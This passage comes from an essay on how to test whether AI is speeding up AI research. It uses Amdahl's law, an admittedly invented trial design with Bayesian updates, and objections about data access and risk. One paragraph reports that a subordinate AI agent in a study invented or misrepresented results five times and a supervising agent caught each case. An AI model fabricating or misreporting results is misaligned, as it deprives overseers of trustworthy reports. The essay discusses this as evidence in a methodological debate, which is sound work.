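A speed-up alone would not prove them right. Toner and colleagues describe several ways in which it could stall. One is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

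*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

If AI does half of the work in research ten times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed. Research could also speed up without faster progress if discoveries get harder to make, so a fair test has to measure both the speed of the work and the progress that results.

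The design below is an illustration. Nobody has agreed to it, and its thresholds and probabilities are invented.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Proponents' prediction | Each new model speeds up research more than the last, and AI methods improve at least twice as fast as before |
| Sceptics' prediction | The speed-up levels off, or methods improve less than twice as fast |
| Measure of the work | Time that researchers need to finish similar projects, with the auditor randomly assigning each project to one of three successive models or to no AI |
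| Measure of progress | How quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls |
| Data holder | An auditor whom both sides accept, working inside at least two AI companies |
| Pass | Both of the proponents' predictions come true, the second for 12 months in a row |
| Fail | Either prediction is false |
| No result | A company withholds data, or fewer than three models appear in 18 months |

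The rivals would first have to agree on several auxiliary assumptions. The most important is how much progress would have sped up without AI's help, because companies have also hired more people and bought more computers. Suppose they agree that this growth alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast. If the auditor then finds that progress is 2.4 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of only 1.6, and the proponents' prediction fails.

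They must also agree on what "performance" means. METR notes that the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, misses improvements that companies make after the main training, such as those behind reasoning models. The projects have to resemble the work that drives progress. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of that work is open-ended, so the auditor could draw projects at random from the companies' own lists. The proponents should choose and tune the software around the models before the trial, so that they could not blame it for a failed run afterwards. Two thirds of the respondents in the CRUX survey thought that weak software might explain such a failure.

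Both sides then agree on how likely a pass is if the loop is real and if it isn't, and write this down. Suppose a pass is 60% likely if the loop is real and 10% likely if it isn't. A pass then favours the loop by 6 to 1, and a fail counts against it by 2.25 to 1 (0.9/0.4).

| Confidence that the loop has started | Before | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 70% | 93% | 51% |
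| Sceptic | 10% | 40% | 5% |

A fail is weaker evidence because a real loop might be too slow to reach the threshold within 18 months. A proponent who worries about this, or about poor tools, has to lower the 60% before the trial and cannot use it as an objection afterwards. One trial would not make the rivals agree, but each would know how much to change their view, which the consciousness theorists never settled.

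### Objections

AI companies hold the data, and Toner and colleagues say that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, which companies may choose with investors in mind. Forcing companies to disclose more could backfire if their lawyers then became stricter about informal sharing. Outsiders can also be unable to test the models themselves. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

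To protect trade secrets, the auditor could publish only an index of progress. The companies could promise in advance to allow publication of any result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures the auditor could use as checks, such as how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital. But if the companies refuse, the rivals can test only the first of the proponents' two predictions, and only on public models.

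AI systems also change during a study. When Kirgis and colleagues published their results on Opus 4.8 in August 2026, they were already planning to test Opus 5. The illustrative design makes the change of model part of the experiment, but three models allow only two comparisons between successive models. The work may change too, as researchers find new tasks that AI can't do. If the auditor kept the original projects throughout, the final results would describe an outdated job. Replacing half of the projects each time would help, though the old and new halves might then give different results.

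The hardest objection is that nobody can run a catastrophe as an experiment, but researchers can look for warning signs in a controlled setting. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the agent in charge caught all five. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on what would count as a warning sign, a sceptic can cite the fact that every case was caught, while a worried researcher can cite the fact that the cases occurred.

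Settling the dispute about research speed would not settle the one about danger. METR also asked about extreme events, such as disasters on the scale of COVID or world energy use halving in a year. The specialists' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. If the companies cooperate, a joint test could show within about two years whether AI speeds up research and whether the effect is growing, but not whether a disaster would follow. It may be possible to make some decisions without that answer. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion in AI abilities is, but they broadly agreed that governments and companies should start preparing for one now.
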